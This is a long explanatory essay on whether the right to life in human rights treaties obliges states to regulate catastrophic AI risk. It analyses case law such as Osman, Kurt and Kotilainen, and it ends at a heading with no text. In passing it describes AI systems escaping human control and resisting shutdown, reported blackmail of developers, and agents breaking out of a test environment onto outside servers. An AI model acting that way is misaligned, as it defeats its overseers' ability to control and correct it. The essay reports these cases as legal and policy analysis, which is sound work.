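# The right to life and state duties on catastrophic AI risk

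## What does the right to life require of a state?

The right to life is a human right that forbids governments from killing arbitrarily and requires them to protect the lives of people under their authority. All the main general human rights treaties contain it. It is best known as a limit on killing by soldiers, police officers and executioners. Since the 1970s, judges have also interpreted these treaties as requiring governments to act, so a government can now be held responsible for deaths it did not cause, such as a death in a private hospital or a killing by a violent husband. The law is unsettled on whether these duties require governments to regulate the companies that build advanced artificial intelligence before the technology has killed anyone on a large scale.

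### The wording of the treaties

Four treaties contain most of the law on the right to life. The United Nations' *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966) ("the Covenant") has the widest reach, with 175 parties. Article 6 recognises every human being's "inherent right to life", requires the law to protect it, and provides that no one "shall be arbitrarily deprived of his life".

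The European Convention on Human Rights, which the Council of Europe (1950) drew up for its member states, is more detailed. Article 2 begins "Everyone's right to life shall be protected by law" and prohibits intentional killing, with a closed list of exceptions. One is carrying out a court's death sentence, though later protocols abolish the death penalty for the states that join them. The others cover force that is "no more than absolutely necessary" to defend someone from violence, to make a lawful arrest or prevent an escape, or to put down a riot.

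Article 4 of the Organization of American States' *American Convention on Human Rights* recognizes every person's right "to have his life respected", requires the law to protect that right "in general, from the moment of conception", and forbids arbitrary killing. Article 4 of the Organization of African Unity's *African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights* (1981) declares human beings inviolable, entitles everyone to respect for their life and bodily integrity, and forbids arbitrary deprivation of that right. It does not mention protection by law, but Article 1 obliges states to adopt legislation or other measures to give effect to every right in the Charter.

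Under the Covenant and the American Convention, governments may not suspend the right to life even in an emergency, when they may suspend many other rights. The European Convention makes an exception only for deaths from lawful acts of war, and the African Charter has no suspension clause.

None of the articles spells out what protection consists of. Judges and experts have inferred this from the words "protected by law" and a general promise at the start of each treaty. States that join the Covenant undertake "to respect and to ensure" the rights in it. The American Convention uses the same verbs, and the European Convention uses "secure". A state can respect a right by not interfering with it, but must take action to ensure it.

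### Not killing, and protecting

The Human Rights Committee, the UN's expert body for the Covenant, interpreted Article 6 in its 2018 *General comment No. 36*, which divides states' duties according to those verbs. States must refrain from conduct that results in arbitrary deprivation of life. They must also "exercise due diligence" to protect people against killing by persons or entities whose conduct is not the state's own. Lawyers call the first duty a negative obligation and the second a positive obligation.

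Courts apply a much stricter standard to killing than to failing to protect. When police shoot someone, the European test is whether the force was absolutely necessary, and the state has no discretion, whereas when the complaint is that the state did too little, the test is whether it acted reasonably. Vladislava Stoyanova's *Positive Obligations under the European Convention on Human Rights* (2023) gives a partly logical explanation. A state that restricts a right disproportionately can comply only by stopping, but a state that failed to protect someone could usually have protected them in several ways, and not choosing the best one is not necessarily a breach. This matters for AI because a government accused of failing to license developers will reply that it relied on inspections or liability law instead. To win, the claimant would have to persuade the court that the government's measures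 as a whole were unreasonable.

Stoyanova concedes that the line between acts and omissions is hard to draw for a modern state, which regulates nearly everything and so contributes to most outcomes. She keeps the distinction because a state omits countless things every day, and it would be absurd to hold it responsible for each of them. Some criterion is therefore needed to identify the omissions for which it is responsible.

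### Three kinds of protective duty

The **framework duty** is the duty to have laws, institutions and supervision that protect life in general. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025), a summary of case law by the Court's staff, states must make regulations that compel public and private hospitals to protect their patients' lives, and must supervise and enforce those regulations. Once an adequate system is in place, a surgeon's error of judgment does not by itself put the state in breach. A gap in the regulations is a breach only if the claimant shows that it harmed the patient. The same duty covers any activity in which life may be at stake, and the Court has applied it to trains, playgrounds, building sites and deep-sea diving.

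The **operational duty** is the duty to take specific steps against a particular known danger. In *Y and Others v. Bulgaria* (2022), a man killed his wife after harassing her for nine months. They had lived apart for three years. She had complained to the authorities, who responded promptly only once and never properly assessed the danger. Protective orders were in place but had no tangible effect. The Court found that a proper assessment would have revealed the risk to her life, and that Bulgaria had failed to protect her. In the European system, the duty arises only if the authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a "real and immediate" risk to life. This test comes from *Osman v. the United Kingdom* (1998) and fits awkwardly with dangers to a whole population.

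The **procedural duty** is the duty to find things out and make them known. After a fatal train crash, the state must investigate what happened and who was responsible. The Human Rights Committee says investigations must be independent, prompt and transparent, and should serve partly to draw lessons that prevent a repetition. The Committee extends the duty to cases where someone used potentially lethal force but nobody died. The duty also includes assessing risks beforehand and informing the public about them, although the European Court usually treats both as parts of the framework and operational duties.

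Stoyanova shows that the operational duty, in its classic form, depends on knowledge about a particular person in danger, whereas the framework duty applies all the time. Under the framework duty, it is enough that the state knew, or should have known, of a general problem, and the person who brings the case "simply happens to be a representative victim" of it. Nobody can name in advance the people whom an AI disaster would kill, so the framework duty seems to fit the argument about AI better.

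### Due diligence and its limits

The duty to protect life is one of due diligence, under which a state is responsible only if it knew or should have known of the risk and failed to take reasonable measures against it. Stoyanova describes a spectrum that runs from this standard to strict liability, where a state is responsible as soon as harm occurs, whatever it knew. The *Corfu Channel* case of 1949 illustrates due diligence outside human rights law. The International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for mines in its waters because it knew of them, or must have known, and had warned no one.

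The words "ought to have known" prevent a government from escaping the duty by not looking for risks. A government also cannot defend itself by showing that its negligence was less than gross; the European Court rejected that argument when the United Kingdom made it in *Osman*.

Lawyers call this a duty of means, not of result, so harm can occur without a breach. In *Ribcheva and Others v. Bulgaria* (2021), an officer from a specialised unit died during a planned police operation. The European Court of Human Rights found that the authorities had made mistakes in planning and execution, but concluded that they had taken reasonable steps to reduce the risk to him. The Court also tries to judge a government by what it knew at the time.

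The European Court also holds that the duty must not impose an "impossible or disproportionate burden" on the authorities, because modern societies are difficult to police, human conduct is unpredictable, and states must choose between priorities with limited resources. The Human Rights Committee similarly requires "reasonable, positive measures" that do not burden states disproportionately. The European Court also leaves states a margin of appreciation, meaning room to choose how to comply, and has called that margin wide in "difficult social and technical spheres", a description that fits AI policy well.

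So the standard probably favours a government that has studied the danger and settled on light regulation over one that never studied it. In *Kurt v. Austria* (2021), another domestic violence case, the Court made the adequacy of the authorities' risk assessment part of its review, separate from the measures they took afterwards.

It is difficult to say in the abstract how far the duty could extend. The European Court declined in 1988 to develop a general theory of positive obligations and has decided case by case since. Stoyanova finds no limit, in principle, on the situations in which such obligations may arise, and the argument about AI depends on this. But she worries that almost any harm could support a claim that the state should have prevented it, and that a state that must prevent everything will intrude on the freedoms that human rights law exists to protect.

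### Who interprets the treaties, and which states they bind

The European Court hears complaints from individuals against states that have joined the European Convention. Under Article 46, a final judgment binds the state that lost the case. Other member states are not formally bound, but they can expect the same outcome if they do the same thing, and national courts across Europe follow the Court's reasoning. The Convention's preamble gives states the primary responsibility for securing the rights, with a degree of discretion (the "margin of appreciation") and under the Court's supervision. The Inter-American and African systems also have courts, whose judgments bind the states that have accepted their jurisdiction.

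The Covenant has no court of its own. The Human Rights Committee consists of eighteen experts, elected by the member states, who serve in a personal capacity. It publishes general comments, which explain what an article means, and examines the reports that every party must submit on its own record. It also decides individual complaints, in decisions called "views", but only against states that have joined a separate treaty, the First Optional Protocol. By July 2024, 116 states had done so. General comments and views are authoritative but not formally binding. The International Court of Justice held in the *Diallo* case (2010) that it should give "great weight" to the Committee's interpretation of the Covenant. Governments can publicly disagree with a general comment, and some do.

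Only a handful of countries host frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Their positions differ sharply.

| State | Covenant | Individual complaints to the Human Rights Committee | Regional court for right-to-life claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Ratified in 1992 | No | None; signed the American Convention in 1977 and never ratified it |
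| China | Signed in 1998, not ratified | No | None |
| United Kingdom | Ratified in 1976 | No | European Court of Human Rights |
| France | Joined in 1980 | Yes, since 1984 | European Court of Human Rights |

No international human rights court can rule against the United States or China on this question, though they have the most important AI developers. The United States is bound by Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and must report on its compliance, but individuals cannot complain to the Human Rights Committee about breaches. China has signed but not ratified the Covenant, so it must only refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. A binding international judgment on AI and the right to life is realistic against Britain or France, though people outside those countries might have difficulty obtaining one.

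The European Court has at least hinted that leading in a technology gives a state greater duties. *The European Convention on Human Rights and The European Social Charter*, the Council of Europe's guidance on how the two treaties apply to AI, cites the Court's 2008 judgment in *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom*. The Court held that a state "claiming a pioneer role" in new technologies "bears special responsibility for striking the right balance". That case concerned the police keeping DNA samples and fingerprints, so it was about privacy and the state's own conduct. Applying the remark to private companies and mass deaths would require an argument that the Court has not made.

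### The danger in question

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that advanced AI causes mass deaths. It could do so in three ways. The first is misuse, in which people who want to kill get help from an AI model, for example to make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. The second is loss of human control, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop or correct it. The third is the failure of vital systems, in which hospitals, electricity or water supplies come to depend on AI that then breaks down, or that someone disables, in many places at once.

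Two of these routes resemble dangers that the Human Rights Committee already asks states to guard against. Misuse resembles terrorism, and the Committee expects adequate preventive measures where states can reasonably foresee killings by terrorist groups. For the failure of vital systems, it tells states to prepare contingency plans, where necessary, for disasters that include radioactive accidents and "massive cyberattacks resulting in disruption of essential services". Loss of control fits less easily, because no human being in that scenario intends anyone's death, and the Committee's duty of due diligence concerns threats from "private persons and entities", which an AI system is not. The duty would have to attach to the company that trained or released the system, much as it attaches to the operator of a chemical plant when a reaction runs out of control.

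## Who argues that this duty already covers advanced AI?

Few lawyers have argued this at length, and no court or UN treaty body appears to have ruled on it. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, three law professors at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, makes the fullest argument. Other scholars have published little, if anything, in direct reply. Several officials have taken similar positions without asserting that states have a legal duty.

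### Five steps to a duty to regulate

Druzin and colleagues write about human extinction, the extreme case of catastrophic AI risk. Their argument runs as follows:

1. There is a chance, above zero but of unknown size, that advanced AI will cause human extinction. This is a claim of fact, though a court would need some way to handle experts who disagree about it.
2. Precaution is a general principle of international law, so scientific uncertainty does not excuse a state that puts off action against serious or irreversible harm. This needs support from the cases, because lawyers dispute both the principle's legal status and its reach beyond the environment.
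3. The right to life obliges states to protect people from private companies as well as from the state's own agents. Courts already accept this.
4. The obligation covers grave threats that are uncertain and not imminent. This is the step that most needs support from the cases.
5. States must therefore regulate the development of AI. This follows only if the cases also show that lighter measures fall outside a state's margin of appreciation.

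Druzin and colleagues say engineers have not worked out how to keep control of a system more intelligent than its makers, or how to give it goals that match human ones. Even a system that was not hostile might resist being switched off, because it could not reach its goal once it was off. They cite a 2022 survey of language-technology researchers in which over a third said AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. They accept that scientists disagree about whether the threat exists, but argue that waiting for proof is dangerous because humanity may get only one attempt at controlling such a system. They quote Robert van Lierop of Vanuatu, who said "The proof, we fear, will kill us" when he argued for precaution in the 1991 climate negotiations.

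The duty has to fall on states because international law does not directly impose human rights obligations on companies. Under the UN's 2011 guiding principles on business, companies should respect human rights, but the principles are not binding. Druzin and colleagues also argue that the duty applies when humans lose control of an AI system, even though nobody intends the resulting deaths. In *Budayeva and Others v. Russia* (2008), the European Court applied the duty to protect life to mudslides, so the duty can cover threats that no person caused. They add that the stricter duty not to kill applies where a state builds AI itself, and that the state must reconsider the programme if designers cannot make a system that respects the right to life.

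Druzin and colleagues consider the European Court's test of a real and immediate risk too narrow for deciding whether an uncertain threat is enough to trigger the duty. They treat it as a rule for police who must protect particular people. They prefer the Human Rights Committee's test of a reasonably foreseeable threat, under which a state can breach its duty even if nobody has died. They also quote Yuval Shany, the lead author of the Committee's general comment on the right to life, who said that states must deal with the causes of a violation because they cannot intervene at the very last minute.

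Druzin and colleagues overstate how well the authorities they cite support their argument. The Committee and the Inter-American Court of Human Rights have both endorsed precaution, but for damage to the environment. In *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), the Committee considered harm that rising seas might do in 10 to 15 years, and found no breach of the right to life. The European Court relied on the precautionary principle in *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), a case about a gold mine, but under the right to private and family life. Druzin and colleagues extend these cases to AI by appealing to the principle of effectiveness, under which courts interpret rights so that they protect people in practice. Courts do reason this way, but a cautious judge could accept the principle and still confine precaution to the environment.

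Druzin and colleagues conclude from European case law that states must at least keep assessing the risks and have rules on licensing, security and supervision. They also infer a duty to cooperate with other states, since companies and countries in a race have little reason to slow down alone. They leave the design of the regulation open and invite others to take it up.

In one passage, Druzin and colleagues go much further, arguing that developers should bear the burden of proof and that states should keep AI products off the market until people fully understand their potential adverse effects, including any threat of extinction. Taken literally, this would probably stop every frontier model. They concede that shifting the burden of proof lacks sufficient international support, and the International Court of Justice refused in *Pulp Mills* (2010) to infer such a shift from precaution. The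 general claim is easier to accept because it leaves the form of regulation open, but a claimant would have to tell a court what the state should have done.

### A narrower case against the United States

A shorter argument from 2023 relies only on Article 6 of the Covenant, so it does not depend on precaution being a general principle of law. The Human Rights Committee reads Article 6 as requiring parties to the Covenant, including the United States, to take adequate preventive measures against reasonably foreseeable threats to life. The evidence that the US government foresaw this threat is a sentence in the White House's 2023 update to its AI research strategy, which lists "the existential risk associated with the development of artificial general intelligence" among long-term risks. Artificial general intelligence means a system that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work.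 The government also knew that OpenAI and other companies were trying to build such a system. According to this argument, doing nothing could breach Article 6 because the government could easily have introduced licensing and supervision.

The quotation makes it hard for the government to plead ignorance, but it does not show how likely officials thought the danger was. The Committee's test includes the word "reasonably", which presumably requires more than a bare possibility. Druzin and colleagues quote a similar admission from Britain, where a claim has better prospects. Oliver Dowden, then deputy prime minister, told the UN General Assembly in September 2023 that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority".

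The United States also rejects the legal premises. In its 2017 comments on the draft of General comment 36, it disputed the Committee's view that states owe the duty to people abroad and must protect people from private companies. It has accepted a procedure that lets other states bring complaints against it to the Committee, but the Committee cannot impose sanctions.

There is also an objection of principle, that such a duty would have no limits and the United States would have to prevent every death in the world that it could. The Committee rules that out by requiring only reasonable measures, and states' duty to people abroad covers harm from activities within their territory or control. A government need not cure malaria everywhere, but it may be answerable for a company on its soil whose product kills foreigners. The duty is still very wide. Exported cigarettes kill people with far more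 certainty than AI does, and if foreseeability were enough, states would have to act against them first. Supporters of the AI claim need to explain why scale and irreversibility should count for more than certainty, and they usually cite precaution.

### What officials have said

Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, opened a session of the Human Rights Council in Geneva on 7 September 2026 by saying he shared the fear of people inside the industry that advanced AI might be an "existential risk to humanity" (Türk 2026, *HRC63*). He asked the countries that host AI developers, and those in the supply chain, to agree on red lines and accept independent verification. He also called AI "too powerful" if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails developers to avoid being switched off.

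The remark about escape seemed to refer to real events, according to Katanich (2026), in *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose ‘existential risk to humanity’*. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test environment and run code on dozens of servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) argues that the case for red lines, which used to rest on extrapolation, now rests partly on incident reports. That strengthens the factual step in the argument for a duty to regulate but does not settle it, because escaping from a test is still a long way from killing people.

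Türk's passage on AI did not mention the right to life or any existing legal obligation. A week later he wrote to states and developers, urging them to govern frontier models in a way "grounded in international human rights law", according to The New Indian Express' *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026). This is closer to a legal claim, but he was asking for rules that he evidently thinks do not yet exist. Neither he nor the Council can bind states.

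His office had used more legal language in June, in a report on states' obligations throughout the life of an AI system. According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2026), a summary of that report, the office recommended applying the precautionary principle to AI. It said states should not deploy AI, and should prohibit others from deploying it, in fields such as policing, border control and military operations if they cannot effectively reduce the risks. This supports Druzin and colleagues' argument, since UN human rights officials are applying precaution outside environmental law. But the dangers in the summary are mostly discrimination, surveillance and bad automated decisions. The recommended limits also apply to where AI is used, while a duty to prevent extinction would also have to cover how companies train it.

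The nearest thing to a binding rule is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which its Committee of Ministers adopted in May 2024 as the first binding international treaty on AI. It requires parties to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks to human rights throughout a system's life. Article 16(4) requires each party to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban or other appropriate measures" for certain uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Druzin and colleagues cite this clause in arguing for keeping untested products off the market. The clause is much weaker than such a rule, because it obliges a government only to consider a ban, lets it judge which uses are incompatible, and does not mention development. Each party may also choose to apply the treaty's rules to private companies or to take "other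 appropriate measures" towards them.

The Council of Europe's AI treaty was not yet in force in mid-2026. The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories when Albania signed on 15 June. The treaty needs five ratifications to take effect, including three from Council of Europe members. The European Union, which is not a member, ratified on 15 May, but the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* showed no date of entry into force at the end of June.

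For states that already belong to the European Convention on Human Rights, the Council of Europe handbook on AI matters more. It applies positive obligations to AI, including where the threat comes from private companies. These obligations "may require" states to assess the risks of AI systems and reduce any risks they find. The handbook cites *Osman* for the duty to protect people from foreseeable risks, apparently on the assumption that the Court will use its existing tests. The handbook does not mention mass deaths, and "may" leaves open when the obligation arises.

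Academic work on AI and the right to life has mostly concerned dangers other than catastrophic risk. The Slovenian state research agency has funded a University of Ljubljana project on the state's negative and positive obligations to protect life as AI develops. Sancin (2024), in *Agora*, introduced a set of articles from work linked to the project, covering autonomous weapons, humanitarian aid, space and the workers in AI supply chains. Shany's article was about weapons. Sancin stressed that AI can protect life as well as endanger it, and the main objection to precaution starts from that point.

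### Could regulation itself cost lives?

The legal scholar John McGinnis argued in *The Folly of Regulating against AI's Existential Threat* (2022) that regulators should wait until they know more, because AI's benefits are certain and substantial, whereas there is no consensus that it threatens human existence. Writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin made a similar argument in 2019. They warned that precaution would discourage innovation and reduce economic growth.

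In a right-to-life case, the strongest form of this argument is that regulation can also lead to deaths. McGinnis observed that obstructing innovation "may create harm itself". If AI speeds up the discovery of a drug and regulation delays it by a year, some patients will die who would otherwise have lived, and the state owes them a duty too. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI encourages states to use AI to improve health and protect the right to life.

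Druzin and colleagues reply by citing Cass Sunstein, the American legal scholar on whom McGinnis relies. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein criticised the precautionary principle as paralysing because it can forbid both regulation and inaction. But for potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, he proposed an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle". Regulators following it would leave a large margin of safety and look for the cheapest way to achieve that margin, without first having to show that the benefits exceed the costs. The 1992 Rio Declaration, the best-known statement of precaution, likewise refers to "cost-effective measures".

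This is a good answer to Castro and McLaughlin, whose concern is mainly economic, but it answers the objection about lost lives less fully. Choosing the cheapest measure helps only if there is one that barely delays medicine, such as licensing the few most capable general models and leaving specialised medical tools alone. Keeping every product off the market until people fully understand it would delay medicine too much. Sunstein's exception also applies only if the probability is unknowable. The New Indian Express reported that an Anthropic employee put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent, while others dismiss the idea as fiction. Disagreement that wide suggests that nobody has a reliable figure, though a government with its own careful, low estimate would say that the exception does not apply. In court, the government would have a margin of appreciation,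 so it would need to show only that it had weighed the lives on both sides and reached a reasonable decision, not that its critics were wrong.

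## Can a risk to everyone be a real and immediate risk?

The European Court's test of a real and immediate risk began as a rule for police who must protect particular people, and Druzin and colleagues set it aside for that reason. But the Court has since applied the test to threats against crowds, and anyone who sued Britain or France there would have to meet it or find a way around it.

### Osman and the reasons for a strict test

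Paul Paget-Lewis, a London schoolteacher, became obsessed with a pupil called Ahmet Osman. According to the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Osman v. the United Kingdom* (1998), the headmaster told the police about this in March 1987. Graffiti about the boy appeared around the school, his file went missing, and Paget-Lewis changed his own surname to Osman. Someone repeatedly damaged the family's home and car. That December Paget-Lewis drove into a van carrying one of Ahmet's friends and, according to the driver, said he would be "doing life" in a few months. The police went to arrest him for criminal damage, did not find him, and listed him as wanted. In March 1988 he shot Ahmet's father dead and wounded Ahmet. He then wounded the deputy head, whom he blamed for the loss of his job, and killed the deputy head's son.

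The family's right-to-life claim failed. They had to show that the police knew, or ought to have known at the time, that one or more identified people faced a "real and immediate risk" to their lives from someone's criminal acts. They also had to show that the police failed to take reasonable measures within their powers that might have avoided that risk.

Each part of the test counted against the Osmans. The judges considered what the police could have known in 1987. A psychiatrist had interviewed Paget-Lewis three times without finding mental illness, and the education authority had let him teach again at other schools. On whether the risk was real, the judges noted that none of the vandalism threatened life and that no evidence tied him to it. His threats seemed to be aimed at the deputy head, if at anyone, so they did not identify the Osmans as the people in danger. The family could not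 point to a "decisive stage" at which the danger to them became immediate. The judges also doubted that searching his home or trying to detain him in hospital would have stopped him.

The Court was this strict partly because it wanted to avoid overburdening the police and to protect suspects. If the police had to act on every suspicion, they would search homes and make arrests without the evidence that the rights to liberty and privacy require. The concern for suspects carries little weight for an AI developer, because requiring safety tests for a licence does not put anyone in prison. But the concern about burden applies fully to AI policy, where a government has limited staff and many other dangers to deal with.

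### When nobody can name the victims

The Court relaxed the requirement that the person at risk be identifiable in *Mastromatteo v. Italy* (2002), which concerned a murder by convicts who were on prison leave or serving part of their sentences outside. It accepted that a state may have to protect the public at large from such prisoners, though it did not find Italy in breach. In *Bljakaj and Others v. Croatia* (2014), a mentally disturbed man killed his wife's lawyer after the police had had him under their control earlier that day. The Court held that the risk was real and immediate, although nobody could have identified the lawyer as a target beforehand. In both cases, the killer had recently been under the state's control.

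On 1 September 2004, terrorists took more than 1,100 people hostage at a school in Beslan, in southern Russia. Some 334 civilians died, 186 of them children. According to the European Court of Human Rights' summary of *Tagayeva and Others v. Russia* (2017), the authorities had known for at least several days that terrorists were planning to attack a school in the area on that date, but not which one. The Court nevertheless found a real and immediate risk to the lives of "the potential target population". It accepted that the police must have some choice of tactics, but held that Russia had done too little. More than thirty attackers travelled at least 35 kilometres and met one police officer, whom they disarmed, and a single unarmed policewoman was guarding a gathering of over 1,000 people.

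The Court contrasted Beslan with *Finogenov and Others v. Russia*, about the 2002 siege of a Moscow theatre with over 800 people inside. Terrorists had already taken hostages on a large scale at a hospital in Budennovsk in 1995 and in Kizlyar in 1996, so the government knew that such attacks happened. The Court still declared the complaint about prevention inadmissible, because there was no evidence that the authorities had specific information about the attack on the theatre. This is an awkward precedent for a claim about AI. Although a whole population can count as the people at risk, knowing that a type of disaster could happen, even one that had happened before, was not enough to create the operational duty.

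### A breach without an immediate risk

In September 2008 the police in Kauhajoki, Finland, learned that a 22-year-old student had posted videos of himself firing a gun. He also belonged to an online group named after the Columbine school massacre. Some officers suspected that he might attack a school and got permission to take his gun, but he had left town for the weekend. On Monday a chief inspector interviewed him for about 15 minutes and let him keep the gun. The next morning the student killed ten people at his college and then himself.

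In *Kotilainen and Others v. Finland* (2020), the European Court of Human Rights found no real and immediate risk that the police should have recognised, because the gunman's posts contained no threats, but it still found Finland in breach. The Court reasoned that guns are so dangerous that the authorities who license them owe a "special duty of diligence" and must intervene when they learn facts that cast doubt on an owner's fitness. Finnish law allowed the police to take the gun on slight grounds, and doing so would barely have interfered with anyone's rights. The Court treated this breach as separate from whether leaving the gunman his gun had caused the killings. A commentator on Strasbourg Observers (2020), a blog about the Court, concluded that the police must act on concrete suspicions about gun owners as well as on imminent danger.

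Judge Tim Eicke, the only dissenter, accused the majority of devising a rule with hindsight. He argued that *Mastromatteo* concerned prisoners in the state's charge and did not support a general duty to protect the public. He also noted that terrorists increasingly kill with vehicles and knives, and said that the Court's principles must work beyond the facts of one case. In *Svrtan v. Croatia* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights nonetheless followed the majority's reasoning. A man with an alleged history of violence and illegal gun ownership had accidentally shot a twelve-year-old boy. The judges again found no real and immediate risk, but again found a breach, because the authorities had not acted promptly on serious allegations about the man's weapons.

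### Dangers that have existed for years

In May 2012 a woman in Austria told the police that her husband had raped her and was threatening to kill her and their children. The police barred him from the family home. Three days later he went to the children's school and fatally shot their son. In *Kurt v. Austria* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights held by ten votes to seven that Austria had not breached the right to life. The majority reasoned that what the police knew pointed to violence at home, mainly against the mother, and not to a risk to the boy's life at school. Weinberger (2021) called the decision "highly divisive".

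The judges agreed on the general principles, though, and these matter more for AI. They said that "immediate" has no precise definition and that they already applied it flexibly to domestic violence, which tends to get worse. In *Opuz v. Turkey* (2009), a man with six reported episodes of violence was prowling around his wife's property with knives and guns. The Court treated the danger as immediate even though nobody could have predicted the day of the attack.

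How long a threat has existed does not determine whether it is real and immediate. The European Court of Human Rights' guide cites *Tagiyeva v. Azerbaijan* (2022), in which an unknown person stabbed a writer to death several years after a fatwa against him. The authorities had no duty to take special measures because the family had not shown that the risk was both real and immediate. The guide also describes *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025), about the illegal dumping and burning of hazardous waste, often by criminal gangs. The Court called the risk to life imminent because the applicants had lived for a long time in places the state had identified as polluted. "Imminent" there described exposure that had already begun, regardless of when deaths might occur. The Dutch Supreme Court took a similarly loose view of "immediate" in the *Urgenda* climate case (2019), but the European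 Court, in its own 2024 climate ruling, required some closeness in time between the threat and the harm.

Supporters of a state duty on AI could compare AI to a violent household, since models grow more capable each year and incidents grow more serious. One weakness of the comparison is that in *Kurt* the Court relied on decades of research into how domestic violence escalates, and nobody has a comparable record of how AI incidents turn into mass deaths.

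*Kurt* also sets out how the authorities must assess a danger. The police must start from the victim's own view of it but not rely on that alone. They must also ask the relevant questions on their own initiative, consider everyone who might be at risk, and keep a basic record. The seven dissenters accepted these principles and concluded that only authorities who have made such an assessment can plead that they did not know of the danger. The Court also says it must not judge with hindsight, so a reasonable assessment that later proves wrong does not by itself put the state in breach. But the Court developed this duty to assess in the context of domestic violence, with the help of a treaty on that subject, and has not extended it to new technology.

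### Whether to stretch the test further

Stoyanova's distinction between knowing that a particular person is in danger and knowing of a general problem explains much of this pattern. The police in Kauhajoki knew too little about the student to owe his victims personal protection, but the Finnish state knew that guns were dangerous in general. At Beslan the authorities knew of a group, a district and a date, which was enough to trigger the operational duty even though they had no names.

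The best argument for going further is that some protections take a long time to put in place. The police can guard a school within hours of a warning, but a government cannot write a licensing law and hire inspectors in the days before an AI catastrophe. If the duty begins only when the danger is immediate, it may begin too late for the state to do anything useful. The size of the danger is also relevant. The Court expected more of Russia "in the face of a threat of such magnitude, predictability and imminence", although that phrase puts magnitude alongside the other two, not in place of them.

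Lawyers have asked the European Court of Human Rights to drop the requirement of immediacy in domestic violence cases. In *Kurt*, an Italian network of women's organisations proposed that a "present" risk should be enough. Judge Hüseynov had taken a similar view when the Court first heard the case in 2019. The Grand Chamber, the Court's highest formation, kept the word "immediate" but interpreted it more loosely.

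Eight of the ten judges in the *Kurt* majority warned in an opinion against going much further. They wrote that the operational duty depends on a risk that is "specific in kind and in its object". If a general chance of mass death were enough, the duty would always apply to influenza, road traffic and nuclear weapons, and judges would have to decide whether the state had done everything reasonable about each. They could hardly do so without hindsight, because nobody can say which measures would prevent an event with no known place, date or cause. The argument about time is serious, but the framework duty largely meets it, because that duty applies whether or not a particular danger is close.

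### Two AI cases

Suppose an AI company tells the police that a named customer has been using its model to plan a nerve agent attack on an underground railway. He has bought some of the ingredients and has written that he will act during a festival next month. Now suppose instead that ministers' own advisers report that there is some chance an AI system will escape human control within ten years and kill a great many people. They cannot name a company, a system or a date.

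| Part of the test | A named customer plans an attack | A general chance of escape |
|---|---|---|
| Knew or ought to have known | Yes, once the company's warning arrives | Yes for the general problem, but not for any particular system |
| Real | Yes, if the police can confirm the purchases | In dispute among experts |
| Immediate | Yes; he has begun preparing and has chosen a date | Probably not; the dangerous system may not exist yet |
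| Identified people | Yes; the passengers resemble the "potential target population" at Beslan | Arguable, since the danger is to everyone |
| Reasonable measures | Search, arrest, closing his account | Many are available, but it is hard to show that any would avoid the harm |

The police would have to act against the customer, though they could choose how, and the state would not be in breach merely because they failed. The evidence has to go beyond boasting, given how the Court treated the student's posts in *Kotilainen*. But this duty is to act against one man, and little follows from it about how a state should regulate AI companies.

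The law on AI matters if the police lack the powers they need. In *Kurt* the Court said that national law must give the authorities a sufficient range of measures to choose from. The state might therefore be in breach if no law let the police obtain the customer's conversations or make the company close his account. If the company had noticed the plan and told nobody, the police would not have known about it, and the families would have to argue that the law should have required the company to report it.

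In the escape scenario, a claim fails because ministers know about a kind of event but nothing about a particular one, which is roughly what the Russian authorities knew before the theatre siege. The lack of identified victims is probably not the main difficulty, because if a system would kill everyone, anyone who brings a claim is among the people at risk.

Better information could change that. When OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026, the company, the systems and the outside servers were known. But the disclosed danger was to computers, and in *Kurt* the Court distinguished a risk to life from a risk of lesser harm. A report that an escaped system was interfering with a hospital's equipment would come much closer to meeting the whole test, although the state might by then have few effective measures left.

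### Whether the framework duty can take over

*Kotilainen* shows how a claim can succeed even when the operational duty does not apply. The judges turned to the rules on dangerous activities, under which a state must regulate "the licensing, setting-up, operation, security and supervision of the activity". General knowledge of the danger is enough to trigger this duty. A claimant would first have to persuade the Court that developing advanced AI is a dangerous activity under the line of cases that includes *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), about an explosion at a rubbish tip.

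*Kotilainen* applies more closely to a state that already regulates AI than to one that does not. The Court found nothing wrong with Finland's gun law, but it found a breach because the police failed to use that law when they had concrete doubts about one owner. By analogy, a regulator who learned that a licensed developer was skipping its safety tests might have to intervene before anyone's life was in immediate danger. A state without any licensing has no such power to use, so the claimant would have to show that the lack of a law is itself a breach, which is a larger step.

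The timing of a claim also creates a difficulty. The families in *Kotilainen* and *Svrtan* sued after people had died. According to the Court's guide, people who survive an accident without life-threatening injuries can rely on the right to life only if a dangerous activity put them at "real and imminent risk", and the Court has set a similar condition for complaints about climate change. It has also considered claims from people not yet harmed by a danger, but only where it saw a serious threat to their lives. A claimant who sues before any AI disaster could therefore avoid having to meet the *Osman* test to establish the state's duty, but still have to show something very like it before the Court would consider the right to life at all.

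## What must a state do about dangerous industries, and is AI development one?

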